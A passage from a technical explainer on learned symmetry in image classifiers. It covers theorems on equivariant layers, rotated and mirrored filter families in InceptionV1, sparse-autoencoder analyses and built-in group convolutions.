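The networks trained without labels don't fit the pattern from CIFAR-10. The DINO and MoCo v3 networks have mirror differences of 0.17 and 0.16, lower than the 0.28 and 0.23 of the networks trained on labels without the penalty, but their barriers are higher. Their layers may be less symmetric even though their outputs change little, or the matching method may have failed to find the right order. Because a high barrier can have either cause, it is only weak evidence against symmetry, though a low barrier is good evidence for it.

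Picture width has an inconsistent effect too. Changing it from 224 to 225 pixels, which removes the mismatch from strides, reduced the barrier from 0.005 to 0.00007 in the network with the penalty but raised it from 0.038 to 0.056 in the network without the penalty. Each figure comes from a single network.

### If the whole network is exactly symmetric

The results with the penalty suggest that any network whose outputs respect a symmetry must have layers that respect it too. Shahverdi and colleagues prove a version of this claim. The main idea can be seen in a network with two layers of weights, $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function.

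Suppose that $f$ gives the same output for a picture $x$ and its mirror image $Rx$. Since $f(Rx)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1Rx)$, the weights $(W_1R,\,W_2)$ produce the same outputs as the weights $(W_1,\,W_2)$ for every picture. Now suppose that the network is identifiable. This means that two sets of weights can produce the same outputs only if they differ by a change that the activation function allows, such as a reordering of the hidden units. There must then be a reordering $P$ with

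$$W_1R=PW_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_2=W_2P^{-1}.$$

The equation on the left is the condition for an equivariant first layer. Identifiability also requires each transformation to have only one such $P$. Mirroring a picture twice restores it, so applying $P$ twice must restore the order of the units. The theorem therefore fills a gap in the twin argument. The full proof extends this to deeper networks and to other transformations, including rotations in convolutional networks.

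A unit that has no effect on the output is an obvious exception. Shahverdi and colleagues give an example with two inputs and two hidden units:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output is $-2\,\sigma(x_1+x_2)$, which stays the same when the inputs are swapped. But the lower hidden unit has weights 2 and 3, and no unit has weights 3 and 2. This doesn't affect the network's output, because the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 0. Setting the unit's weights to zero would make the layer symmetric without changing what the network computes. So the theorem guarantees only that some set of weights with the same outputs has symmetric layers, and training may have found a different set. In a trained first layer, a filter whose output later layers multiply by 0 could have any shape, including noise left over from its random start.

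### Why ReLU is still an open case

Mathematicians have proved identifiability for Tanh and for a broad family of S-shaped activation functions. For deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem, with only partial results. One obstacle is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)=a$, the counterpart of the one that let the CIFAR-10 autoencoder bypass GELU. The following network has two inputs and four ReLU units:

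$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)=x_1+x_2.$$

Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't change the output, but it turns the filter (2, 0) into (0, 2), which the layer doesn't contain. All four units affect the output, and none is a stronger or weaker version of another. A ReLU network can therefore compute an exactly symmetric function and still have an asymmetric first layer, even with no dead units.

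This exception could matter for photographs, because trained first layers contain many filters in pairs of opposite sign.

In the example, two units with the filters (1, 1) and (−1, −1) would keep the network's output the same and make the layer symmetric. It is unclear whether every symmetric ReLU network has such a replacement of the same size. Bökman and Kahl prove that one exists for networks with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They also prove that a symmetric two-layer ReLU network must have equivariant layers if both of its weight matrices are invertible. InceptionV1's first layer can't meet that condition, because its 64 by 147 matrix isn't square.

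### What a symmetric layer may look like

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine which filters a layer contains. Mirrored pairs satisfy it, and so does a layer with only symmetric filters.

Some networks can satisfy this condition with waves instead of copies. Shahverdi and colleagues generalise a result from *Harmonics of Learning: Universal Fourier Features Emerge in Invariant Networks* (Marchetti and others, 2024). The earlier result concerns the first layer of networks in which each unit can be rescaled separately and the next layer can undo the change. In these networks, $P$ can be a list of factors, one for each filter, so a filter needs no copy if the transformation only multiplies it by a number. For shifts along a row of pixels whose ends join up, the patterns with this property are waves, the Fourier features of the paper's title. For example, shifting (1, −1, 1, −1)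 by one pixel gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is the original multiplied by −1. Longer waves work in the same way with complex numbers as factors.

ReLU rules this out because it permits only positive factors. Four shifts restore a row of four pixels, so the factor's fourth power must be 1. A positive factor must then be 1 itself, which would make the filter uniform. A ReLU layer that must respect shifts and detect a pattern therefore needs shifted copies of it, unless it uses pairs of opposite sign to get around ReLU.

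Transformers can avoid copies in another way. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to recognise objects from sets of points in space, with 16 rotated versions of each object. A transformer computes a score for each pair of points that sets how much one point affects the other. After training, the resulting weightings hardly changed when an object was rotated. Such scores can depend on the distances and angles between points, which stay the same under rotation, so the network doesn't need a separate detector for each orientation.

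### How training could get there

Neither the twin argument nor the theorem explains how training would turn a random, asymmetric start into a symmetric layer. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth, 2026) studies this for training in very small steps on perfectly symmetric data. A network that starts exactly equivariant stays equivariant, but a random start is almost never exactly equivariant.

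They asked whether symmetric data also keep some other quantity constant during training, which would restrict the values the weights can reach. They prove that in general symmetric data add no such quantity for a finite set of transformations, such as mirroring or quarter turns, and for losses such as the logistic loss. Symmetric data therefore place no new restriction of this kind on the weights of a network with a typical random start. This leaves open whether training moves the weights towards symmetry or away from it.

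Gallev and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularisation, an added cost on the weights, can attract a network towards the symmetric solutions. The one-number example shows how. Adding a cost of $3a^2$ to the loss that favoured lopsided networks gives

$$(a^2-1)^2+3a^2=a^4+a^2+1,$$

which is lowest at $a=0$. A weaker cost, such as $a^2$, would still leave the balanced network worse than a lopsided one. Weight decay, which most image classifiers use, is a cost of this type, but nobody can tell from this example whether its usual strength is enough.

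### When one direction is enough

An asymmetric first layer can also be the better choice. Bökman and Kahl describe a task in which every picture contains a shape and its mirror image. If the network averages each filter's outputs over all positions, it needs a filter for only one of the two versions, because mirroring the picture changes only where that version appears, which doesn't affect the average. The network would fail on a picture with only one version, but the data contain no such picture.

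They give elephant skin as a realistic example, since its wrinkles run in several directions in any one picture. Image classifiers often rely on texture, so a network with few filters might do better to learn several textures in one orientation than one texture in several orientations.

A symmetric network can also be less accurate than an asymmetric one when there are too few units. In the $|x|$ example, a symmetric network with one ReLU unit can only output 0, while an asymmetric one can output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which is correct for all positive inputs. If positive and negative inputs are equally common, this halves the average error. A second unit removes the disadvantage because the symmetric network can then use both $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

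This may be why the most accurate VGG11 networks on CIFAR-10 were only partly symmetric. They had mirror equivariance built into the first two layers, ordinary later layers, and a penalty on the mirror difference for the last four fifths of training. Their accuracy was 91.5 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for networks with equivariance built in throughout. An edge filter is useful for almost every category, so its mirrored copy probably is too, but a mirrored copy of a later unit that detects something more specific may not be.

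### From mirroring to rotation, size and hue

The strongest tests concern left-right mirroring, not the striking rotated, resized and recoloured copies in InceptionV1's first layer. The twin argument doesn't extend to all of those copies. It requires a transformation that only rearranges a filter's weights, since otherwise the twin's starting weights would not be as likely as the original's. It also requires training to treat a picture and its transformed version alike.

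| Transformation | Only moves the weights? | Versions equally likely in usual training? |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirroring | Yes | Yes, with random mirroring |
| Quarter turn | Yes | No |
| Turn by 45 degrees | No | No |
| Doubling in size | No | Partly, with random cropping |
| Hue shift of 120 degrees | Yes | No |

Bökman and Kahl note that their argument also works for quarter turns if the data have that symmetry. Photographs don't, because most have a clear top and bottom. The theorem doesn't cover AlexNet either, since it applies to networks that already treat turned pictures correctly, and AlexNet gets three quarters of them wrong. The rotated copies in ordinary first layers must therefore have another cause, most likely that short edges occur at every angle even in upright photographs.

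An experiment on handwritten digits supports this. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network with 20 channels per layer on three versions of a set of digits. The digits were upright in the first version and had random quarter turns in the other two. The network had to name only the digit in the second version, and both the digit and its angle in the third. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because, when turned, these look too similar to other digits or to themselves.

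To measure equivariance, they rotated a picture, compared each channel's output with the rotated outputs of all 20 channels for the original picture, and kept the highest correlation. To measure invariance, they compared each channel only with itself. Equivariance scores were about the same for all three versions of the task up to the late layers, so rotating the training pictures had no visible effect on the early layers. Equivariance was also much higher than invariance in the early layers, which suggests that they held the same pattern at several orientations in different channels, more than they held round filters.

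An untrained network might also score well, however, because each score is the best of 20 comparisons and different filters often produce similar outputs for the same picture. Bruintjes and colleagues don't report scores for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the equivariance came from training.

They also measured six existing ImageNet networks, including Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Inception-v3 and another convolutional network, ResNeXt-101, had the highest equivariance to quarter turns throughout their convolutional layers but the lowest at the final output. A vision transformer scored low in its earlier parts and high at the end. Rotated copies inside a network are evidently not a by-product of outputs that stay the same when the image is rotated.

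In networks trained on CIFAR-10, random cropping and RandAugment, a mixture of random distortions, did increase equivariance to shifts from the middle layers on. Random mirroring did not. Narrower networks were also more equivariant than wider ones, which Bruintjes and colleagues take as a sign that equivariance comes from the need to compress. But the individual channels were just as invariant to shifts as the layer was equivariant, so shifted copies in other channels played no part. The result is therefore no reason to expect a narrower first layer to have more complete families of rotated filters.

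Other measurements cover the end of a network better than its beginning. Schlesinger and colleagues trained several types of network on tasks including recognising pictures, colouring them and predicting fluid flow, with ten runs for each combination. They measured the similarities between a layer's responses to different inputs, then compared those similarities before and after rotating the inputs. An exactly equivariant layer scores 1 if rotation changes its responses by an orthogonal matrix. Training on rotated examples raised the final layer's score on most tasks, but not on colouring.

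In a separate test with sets of points, the score fell short of 1 by 0.46 in an untrained network. Ordinary training alone reduced this gap to 0.042, and training on rotated examples instead reduced it to 0.009. The score does not distinguish reordered channels from orthogonal mixtures of channels, so even a perfect score in a first layer would not show that its filters were copies.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, studied hundreds of trained image classifiers and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, whether or not they used convolution. They traced much of the remaining equivariance error to downsampling and to activation functions, which create detail too fine for the pixel grid. Their measure doesn't account for exchanges between channels, so if a quarter turn made two perfectly matched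 edge filters swap outputs, the swap would count as an error.

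## What the repetition shows about learned features

If most filters in a first layer are rotated, resized or recoloured copies of a few templates, someone can understand the layer by studying those templates instead of 64 separate patterns. Olah and colleagues compare this with finding the same function pasted into many places in a computer program, which a reader has to work out only once. The shortcut is safe only if later layers also use the filters as copies of one another, which can be checked in InceptionV1 by looking at the second layer's weights.

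### How the second layer uses pairs of opposite sign

Some second-layer units in InceptionV1 respond to edges of a particular orientation, regardless of which side is dark. They are called complex Gabor units, after the complex cells of the visual cortex, which behave similarly. Their large positive weights come from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign.

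As in the $|x|$ example, adding the outputs of a filter and its negative after ReLU gives the absolute value of the weighted sum, so the total stays the same when light and dark change places. To recover the weighted sum with its sign, the second layer would have to subtract one output from the other. Complex Gabor units add them, so these units at least use the pairs to detect both light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges.

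Adding the outputs of several filters also makes a unit less sensitive to the exact position of an edge. As stripes of the right width and direction slide across the window, one filter's weighted sum follows a cosine. The weighted sum of a second filter, whose stripes are a quarter of a wavelength further along, follows a sine. The table gives the total output after ReLU, where 1 is the highest output of a single filter.

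| Shift of the stripes, in wavelengths | One filter | The filter and its negative | Both filters and their negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single filter gives no output for half of all positions. The pair gives no output only where its weighted sum crosses zero, and at least one filter in the set of four responds at every position. Adelson and Bergen's 1985 energy model instead adds the squares of the weighted sums. Since $\cos^2+\sin^2=1$, the total is the same at every position. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) compares this model with InceptionV1's curve detectors.

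Families of repeated filters make the weights between layers simpler to describe. Suppose the first layer has one edge filter copied in 16 directions, and the second layer has complex Gabor units in eight orientations. These orientations cover only 180 degrees because the units respond the same way whichever side of an edge is dark. Connecting every filter to every unit takes 128 weights. If the copies are exact, each weight depends only on the angle between the filter and the unit, which leaves eight different values. If left and right turns of the same size also give the same weight, only five remain.

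Copies in different hues help later units in a similar way. Olah and colleagues show line detectors whose weights follow the same rule about angles for colour-contrast units of every hue. The weights are positive for units whose two colours lie on either side of the line and negative for units whose colours change along it.

### Where the template is not enough

Olah and colleagues name two limits of this method. Someone first has to find the families by looking through the units, which took the team considerable work. A unit may also have slightly different weights from the rest of its family, or respond to something extra, and a reader who knows only the template would miss this.

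Their diagrams show the method under good conditions. For one they picked four curve detectors with clean weights and even spacing, and for another they picked colour units with a simple pattern of connections. They mention that other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated weights. The team that sorted InceptionV1's early units into families suspected that some of the families were real, but regarded many others as just convenient groupings.

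A ResNet-50 lost some accuracy when Bökman and Kahl averaged it with its mirror image, so small differences between copies may matter. However, the test covered every layer, so it provides little evidence about the first layer alone.

A similar test could measure how much a reader loses by relying on templates in InceptionV1. It would replace each weight between two families with the average over all pairs at the same relative angle, then run the network on its usual test images. The size of any drop in accuracy would show how much classification depends on the differences between copies, which the templates leave out.

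### A network with 16 rotations built in

The families could partly reflect how people sort, since people sorting hundreds of small pictures tend to put similar ones together. Olah and colleagues tested their interpretation by designing a network with families built into it. They modelled it loosely on InceptionV1 and trained it on ImageNet, but gave half of its units 16 rotated copies each and made the other half invariant to rotation.

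They then looked at mixed3b, the last of the layers that they call early vision. Several large families from the same layer of InceptionV1 had counterparts there:

- curve detectors;
- boundary detectors, which combine several cues to find the edge of an object;
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out;
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular direction.

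Olah and colleagues regard this as a difficult prediction that succeeded. The evidence is that the network learned templates for curves and parted fur, and learned them in the rotating half, though the design required neither. The copies are not evidence, because the design produces 16 of whatever the rotating half learns.

The test has several weaknesses. Olah and colleagues matched the families by eye and don't say how many of InceptionV1's families failed to reappear. Curve detectors might also be useful to almost any image classifier, whether or not it organises them into families. In a stricter version, researchers would list in advance which patterns should appear in the rotating half and which in the invariant half, then count the wrong predictions.

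The network also classified badly. Olah and colleagues call its accuracy "abysmal" without giving a figure, though they add that they made no effort to tune it. The two sets of features still matched, so the match evidently doesn't require a well-tuned network. But it's unclear whether a good classifier with 16 built-in rotations would learn the same families.

This kind of test would be weaker in the first layer. A first-layer unit whose response doesn't change with rotation must have a round filter, so every striped or two-sided pattern would have to go into the rotating half, whatever the network learned. That would leave only the templates' stripe widths, hues and proportions to predict.

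### Separate filters or samples of a continuous range

Orientation varies continuously, but a layer has a fixed number of filters. A family could therefore be a few samples from a continuous ring of possible patterns. If so, researchers who study one unit at a time would be dividing the ring somewhat arbitrarily.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for patterns that no single unit represents. The method was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe another network's outputs as a sum of a few patterns,

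$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $x$ is the list of a layer's outputs at one position, $b$ is a constant list, each $d_i$ is a learned pattern across the units, called a feature, and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero. Gorton trained such autoencoders on InceptionV1's first five layers, with twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in the fifth.

The features included curve detectors at angles that none of the known curve units covered. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder broke it down mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton strengthened the penalty on active features, the double-curve feature became weaker and the single-curve ones stronger, which suggests that the unit mixes two separate detectors.

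The second layer also has mixed units, which don't belong to a single family. Gorton's autoencoder split one previously unclassifiable unit into brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. Gorton describes the study as a very early report based on examples, so it doesn't establish how common such units are.

Some of the additional curve detectors might be artifacts of the sparse autoencoders used to find them. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points on a circle, which has no natural divisions. The autoencoders divided the circle into arcs and gave each arc its own feature. Adding features kept reducing the training loss slightly until there were dozens of features.

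When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, however, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the shape. Michaud and colleagues leave open which of the two cases is closer to real networks. Curves in photographs differ in contrast as well as direction, which would spread the points in the second way, but this alone doesn't show how many of Gorton's new detectors are separate parts of the network.

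#### Sorting features automatically

Gorton also tried to remove the need to find families by hand. In Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, the autoencoder receives mixed3b's outputs for an ordinary picture and has to predict the outputs for 32 versions of it, in 16 rotations with and without mirroring. Each feature $\mathbf f_i$ then consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and rotating the feature only reorders its blocks. The similarity between two features is their best match over all 32 transformations:

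$$S_{ij}=\max_g\cos(\mathbf f_i,\,g\,\mathbf f_j).$$

A map based on this measure shows distinct clusters that largely agree with the families people had already described, such as curves, or divots and corners. The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve feature matches itself only after a full turn, while a line feature matches itself after a half turn, as expected from their shapes.

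This is less subjective than sorting pictures, but the measure is designed to group rotated copies. The clusters therefore support the division into kinds of shape, but they can't show whether a family is missing any rotated copies. Gorton compares the map with one from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, in which the families are less distinct. That map uses plain similarity, which treats two rotated copies as different, so part of the difference between the maps may come from the measure. Gorton suggests extending the method to changes of size and hue, which would be needed for the families in the first layer.

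#### One ring instead of many detectors

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that each concept in a network is an independent direction, citing growing evidence that many concepts vary continuously. Goodfire, an AI research company, similarly says that image models represent colour on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness.

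*Structuring Sparsity* replaces single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that switch on together. One block of 16 directions covered InceptionV1's curves at every angle, while each curve unit and each sparse-autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. As a curve turned through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. *Structuring Sparsity* divides this loop into harmonics, parts that go round once, twice, three times and so on during one turn of the curve. The first three harmonics account for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the loop's variance.

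Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describe these harmonics as symmetries the network has learned. They regard the units and the sparse-autoencoder features as fragments of one continuous structure.

A set of ordinary copies would produce such a loop too. Let $t(\theta)$ be a detector's output for a pattern turned by $\theta$ from its preferred angle. If all members of a family have this same curve, shifted to their own angles $\theta_j$, their outputs for a pattern at angle $\theta$ are $t(\theta-\theta_j)$. For a curve that is symmetric about its peak, one can write

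$$t(\theta)=c_0+c_1\cos\theta+c_2\cos2\theta+\dots$$

The outputs of the whole family then trace a closed loop as the pattern turns. Harmonic $\omega$ accounts for a share $c_\omega^2/(c_1^2+c_2^2+\dots)$ of the loop's variance. This share depends only on how the copies' outputs fall off with angle, not on the number of copies.

The smooth first-layer edge filter from the earlier examples shows this. Before ReLU its output is $\cos\theta$, which has only the first harmonic. After ReLU,

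$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta)=\frac1\pi+\frac12\cos\theta+\frac{2}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{2}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\dots$$

After ReLU, the first harmonic has 84 per cent of the variance and the second has 15 per cent. ReLU created the second harmonic without the layer learning any further symmetry. Curve detectors respond to a narrower range of angles, so more of their variance falls in the higher harmonics.

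A line looks the same after a half turn, so its detector has only even harmonics. *Structuring Sparsity* says that units of this kind read from the second harmonic, but the line's shape already explains why they repeat every 180 degrees. The harmonics fit both a continuous ring and separate copies, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

The ring is still a useful description because it also includes the angles between those of the units. If an edge lies halfway between two smooth edge filters 45 degrees apart, each filter responds at 92 per cent of its maximum, and a later layer can compute the angle from the relative strengths of the two responses. A small gap in the family therefore loses little information about coarse edges. Filters with several fine stripes respond to a narrower range of angles, so a gap among them could leave some edges almost undetected.

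Single filters in the first layer remain real parts of the network, because ReLU acts on each one's output separately. A complete account therefore needs both the ring that a family of filters covers together and a list of the filters that cover it. Two layers could cover the same ring, one with 6 filters and the other with 16, and differ in accuracy and in the computation they need.

### Eight filters for a whole network

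Another line of research reduces the filters of depthwise-separable networks to a few templates. These networks carry out convolution in two steps. They first apply one small filter to each channel separately, then mix the channels at every position with weighted sums, so all the spatial patterns are in the first step's filters. *Unveiling the Unseen* automatically sorted millions of these filters and found that they fall into a few clusters in every layer.

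Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, argue that eight patterns are enough. Their search went as follows:

1. They collected the 7 by 7 filters of several trained networks and taught an autoencoder to compress each filter into a single number.
2. They turned 50 evenly spaced numbers back into filters, which gave them 50 candidate patterns.
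3. In a trained network, they replaced every filter with $af'+b$, where $f'$ is the candidate that fits best after multiplication by $a$ and addition of $b$.
4. They removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal cost the least accuracy, and then repeated the search with variations of the ten best.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after the replacement, with no further training. The search used only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

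| Network | Trained filters | Original accuracy | Eight chosen patterns | Ten evenly spaced patterns | Eight random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 76.7% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 0.96% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 78.1% | 70.5% | 1.0% |

The results for HorNet, a different type of network, are good evidence that the patterns are not specific to the network they came from. Using the patterns as replacement filters is also a stricter test than comparing them by eye, because the network has to work with them. Babaiee and colleagues report that networks trained with the eight patterns frozen in place reach more than 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet.

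The number eight is less certain than the finding that a few patterns suffice. Every candidate came from an autoencoder with a one-number code, which limits the choice to a single line through the space of possible filters. The factor $a$ can be negative, so a filter and its negative count as one pattern. Replacing the trained filters with these patterns still lowers accuracy by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points, so the trained filters contain details that the network uses. An earlier design, in *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022), also had eight fixed filters, six for edges and two for blurring, all chosen by hand.

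Lindeberg and colleagues measured the eight patterns and found that some are rotated copies of others. Four are fine edge filters, each centred about 0.6 to 0.7 pixels from the middle of the window, one in each of the four directions along the grid. Two are coarser edge filters, one horizontal and one vertical. The remaining two, a blob and a sharpening filter, are nearly round, so the eight patterns reduce to four templates if quarter turns are ignored.

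The eight include no diagonal edge filters. Lindeberg and colleagues use the steering formula to explain how the network could manage without them. The off-centre filters can also combine to detect lines. In a single row of pixels,

$$(0,-1,1)-(-1,1,0)=(1,-2,1),$$

so subtracting one edge filter from its shifted copy gives a filter for a dark line. Diagonal lines would need a further pattern that is not among the eight, and Lindeberg and colleagues ask whether adding it as a ninth would improve the networks.

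They caution that this explanation holds only for the filters as a population. Each depthwise filter works on a different input channel, so the network never adds two filters for the same channel in exactly these proportions.

The eight-filter claim has limited bearing on the first layer of InceptionV1. It is about depthwise filters and excludes ConvNeXt's first layer, an ordinary convolution that cuts the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The depthwise filters also have no activation function directly after them, whereas the ReLU in InceptionV1 makes it harder for mixtures to replace copies.

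### Building the copies in

Researchers had noticed repeated first-layer filters long before 2020. Some concluded that if a network learns the same pattern repeatedly, a designer could supply the copies and have the network learn only the template. Bergstra and colleagues did this in 2011 with their single Gabor filter, and Cohen and Welling's 2016 networks extended the approach to every layer.

Their method, group convolution, makes two weights equal whenever the units they connect have the same relationship. If $W_{a\to b}$ is the weight from unit $a$ to unit $b$, and $T$ is a rotation, then

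$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

Suppose a second-layer unit has a large weight, to the right of its centre, for the edge filter with its bright side on the right. The copy of this unit turned 90 degrees anticlockwise must have the same weight, above its centre, for the edge filter with its bright side on top. Both the filter and its position have to turn, because turning only the position would produce a unit that detects a different shape.

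It is easy to make mistakes about how rotated and shifted features should interact. One member of Olah's team recalls researchers making such mistakes at whiteboards in 2012, because they weren't using group convolutions. InceptionV1 learns roughly the right arrangement in training. Olah and colleagues show four of its curve detectors at right angles to each other. The weights between these and the curve detectors of an earlier layer both shift from one detector to the next and rotate in space.

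Tying weights across rotations saves a modest number of weights in a first layer. In InceptionV1, 16 templates, each used at four rotations, would produce 64 channels from 2,352 weights instead of 9,408, and the number of weights to the second layer would fall from 4,096 to 1,024. The whole network has several million weights, so the main gain would come from training each template on edges in four directions at once.

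Rotated copies leave fewer channels for different templates. A layer with 64 channels has room for only four templates if each appears at 16 rotations. If half of the channels must be round filters, as in Olah and colleagues' design, only two templates, striped or two-coloured, remain for all sizes and hues. A layer of that size may have contributed to their network's poor accuracy, although the lack of tuning could also explain it. A designer can add channels to compensate, but the network then needs more computation.

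The fact that training produces copies anyway can also be an argument against building them in, since a designer gains less by supplying them. A fixed design also prevents training from adjusting the number of copies of each pattern according to how useful they are. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, so an even spread of angles may not be the best use of a small layer.

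In experiments by Lengyel and colleagues and by Bökman and Kahl, building in the copies changed accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly, by 0.3 percentage points for hue copies on ImageNet. The copies helped much more when training examples were scarce, as with the coloured digits. Building them in is therefore most useful when a network has too few training examples to learn them itself.

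Neither set of experiments used networks with rotation built in, and the largest ordinary image classifiers are trained on far more data than any of these networks. Gruver and colleagues found that larger and more accurate classifiers tend to be more equivariant, which suggests that training can provide some of what a designer would otherwise build in, though it may need more examples or more computation to do so.

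The best copies to build into a network probably differ from layer to layer. In InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common towards the middle of the network, while left-right mirrored pairs become common, for example among detectors for dog snouts. Olah and colleagues suggest using such observations to decide which symmetries to build into each layer. That would mean rotated edges and colour contrasts in the first layer and mirrored pairs in later layers.

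Built-in copies could also make a network easier to study, even if they don't increase its accuracy. Olah and colleagues note that, because of convolution, they already don't have to study the tens of thousands of shifted copies that neuroscientists face in the brain. They hope that a suitable equivariant design could reduce the work on early vision by another factor of ten, which would leave about a hundred templates in place of the 1,056 units in InceptionV1's first five layers. This would help only if the redesigned network classified about as well as the original, and their 16-rotation network did not.
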